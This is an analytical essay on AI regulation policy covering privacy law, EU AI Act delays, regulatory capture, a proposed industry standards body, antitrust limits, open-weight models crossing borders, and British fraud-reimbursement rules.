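Privacy is a rough test of whether law can change what companies care about, because it has had strict rules for longer than other parts of responsible AI work. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

Deng and colleagues link such regulation to the fact that privacy consistently ranks first in surveys of AI practitioners, while results for fairness and transparency vary between surveys.

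Factors other than law could also explain this. Customers tend to put privacy first, and one employee can take some steps to protect it without asking for a budget. But customers can't put much pressure on a company if they don't know what it does with their data, whereas a regulator can demand to know. The regulatory explanation is plausible, but surveying developers before and after a law took effect would test it much better than rankings collected at one time.

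Deng and colleagues also think that companies expand their responsible AI work when they expect regulation. If so, Europe's decision to postpone its high-risk rules may have immediately made that work harder to justify. An employee who had won funding for fairness tests by pointing to the August 2026 deadline would have had to explain why the company still needed the tests that year.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU postponed those demands without fixing them. The two criticisms are compatible, because a badly designed rule may deserve revision even if repeated delays make it hard for companies to prepare.

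Deng and colleagues warn regulators against rewarding procedure over substance. Officials can check whether a company has published a framework far more easily than they can check whether anyone uses it. Regulators could instead test results directly, for example by having outsiders measure how often a model helps with plainly malicious requests. Such tests go out of date quickly, so the regulator would need enough skilled staff to keep replacing them.

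### Who gains from the rules

Large AI companies may support regulation because it hurts their competitors, including the makers of the cheaper Chinese models that Stokel-Walker describes. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics suspect the companies designed their proposals partly to protect their position against smaller rivals.

It is reasonable to suspect that regulation favours large companies, because compliance is often a fixed cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for each of some high-risk systems. The upper figure is about 2% of revenue for a start-up that earns €2 million a year, 20% for one that earns €200,000, and a negligible share for Google. This year's amendments eased some requirements for smaller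 organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes, but a hiring tool can treat applicants unfairly whatever the size of the company that made it. Subsidised tests would lower the cost for small firms without exempting them from the rules.

This criticism applies less to the frontier laws. California's main duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while the milder ones that became law match what the industry already does. Later bills omitted the kill switch in SB 1047, and New York dropped its requirement for outside audits after fierce opposition.

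If companies have captured these laws, the result is weak rules rather than high barriers to entry. A law that copies what the leading companies already do costs them little and won't make them do more, but it can still be useful because it stops less careful competitors from doing less.

A company's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether its proposal is good. The proposal's cost to the company is more informative. A rule that requires companies to publish documents costs Anthropic almost nothing extra, while a rule that could delay its next model might cost it billions.

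### An agreement between rivals

According to Rubio-Licht, frontier companies were discussing a standards body in September, and Demis Hassabis proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That private organisation supervises American stockbrokers. It can work because brokers who deal with the public have to join, a government agency oversees it, and it can fine members or expel them from the business.

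A body without such powers would struggle to hold back a profitable release. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking the rules, and the body detects this with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*. The company has a financial reason to obey only if

*qP* ≥ *G*.

If an early release is worth $1.5 billion to a company and the industry body catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be at least $3 billion to deter it. No company would stay in a voluntary body that could fine it that much.

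Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht, saying that outside testers can find flaws, but without a duty to fix them the tests could end up "as a checkbox exercise". OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require frontier companies to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that companies, including several Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn what they could about the competition.

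Competition law is a further obstacle, because an agreement between companies to delay their products for safety closely resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply and keep prices high. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and held that such arguments should be made to Congress.

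Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats. Mills describes the exemption as narrow, so it probably wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes an opponent telling the companies to stop pretending they need the law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

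A legal requirement avoids most of this problem, because companies that separately obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also let officials, rather than the companies, decide how long a delay should last. The federal government shows little sign of wanting to do this. In June it set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give officials early access to their models, and in October investors and founders were celebrating the White House's hands-off approach (KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*).

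### Rules that stop at borders

National laws are weakest against models that anyone can download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. If American law kept a dangerous ability out of American products, a criminal might therefore be able to get it from an open-weight model about half a year later.

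Half a year would give software companies time to repair the flaws that the new models can find. But a domestic rule that delays American models for longer would cost their developers sales and provide less and less protection, unless China adopted a similar rule. European officials hope for a global agreement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Strict rules may also delay new products in a region. GovAI reported in June that frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and Britain, or not released them there at all. Companies may have several reasons for this, and some of the delays may have given users a safer product. But European customers have to wait, and they also vote for the people who write the rules.

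A model's country of origin matters less when the law applies to whoever uses the model. A European employer that screens applicants with a Chinese model will have to meet the same high-risk rules as one that uses an American model. Such rules work on companies that regulators can find and penalize, but they don't stop a fraudster who runs a voice generator on his own computer.

Governments can give companies other than the AI developer a financial reason to stop fraudsters who use AI. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost. Each now saves money by questioning a suspicious transfer, whichever AI model the fraudster used to clone a relative's voice.
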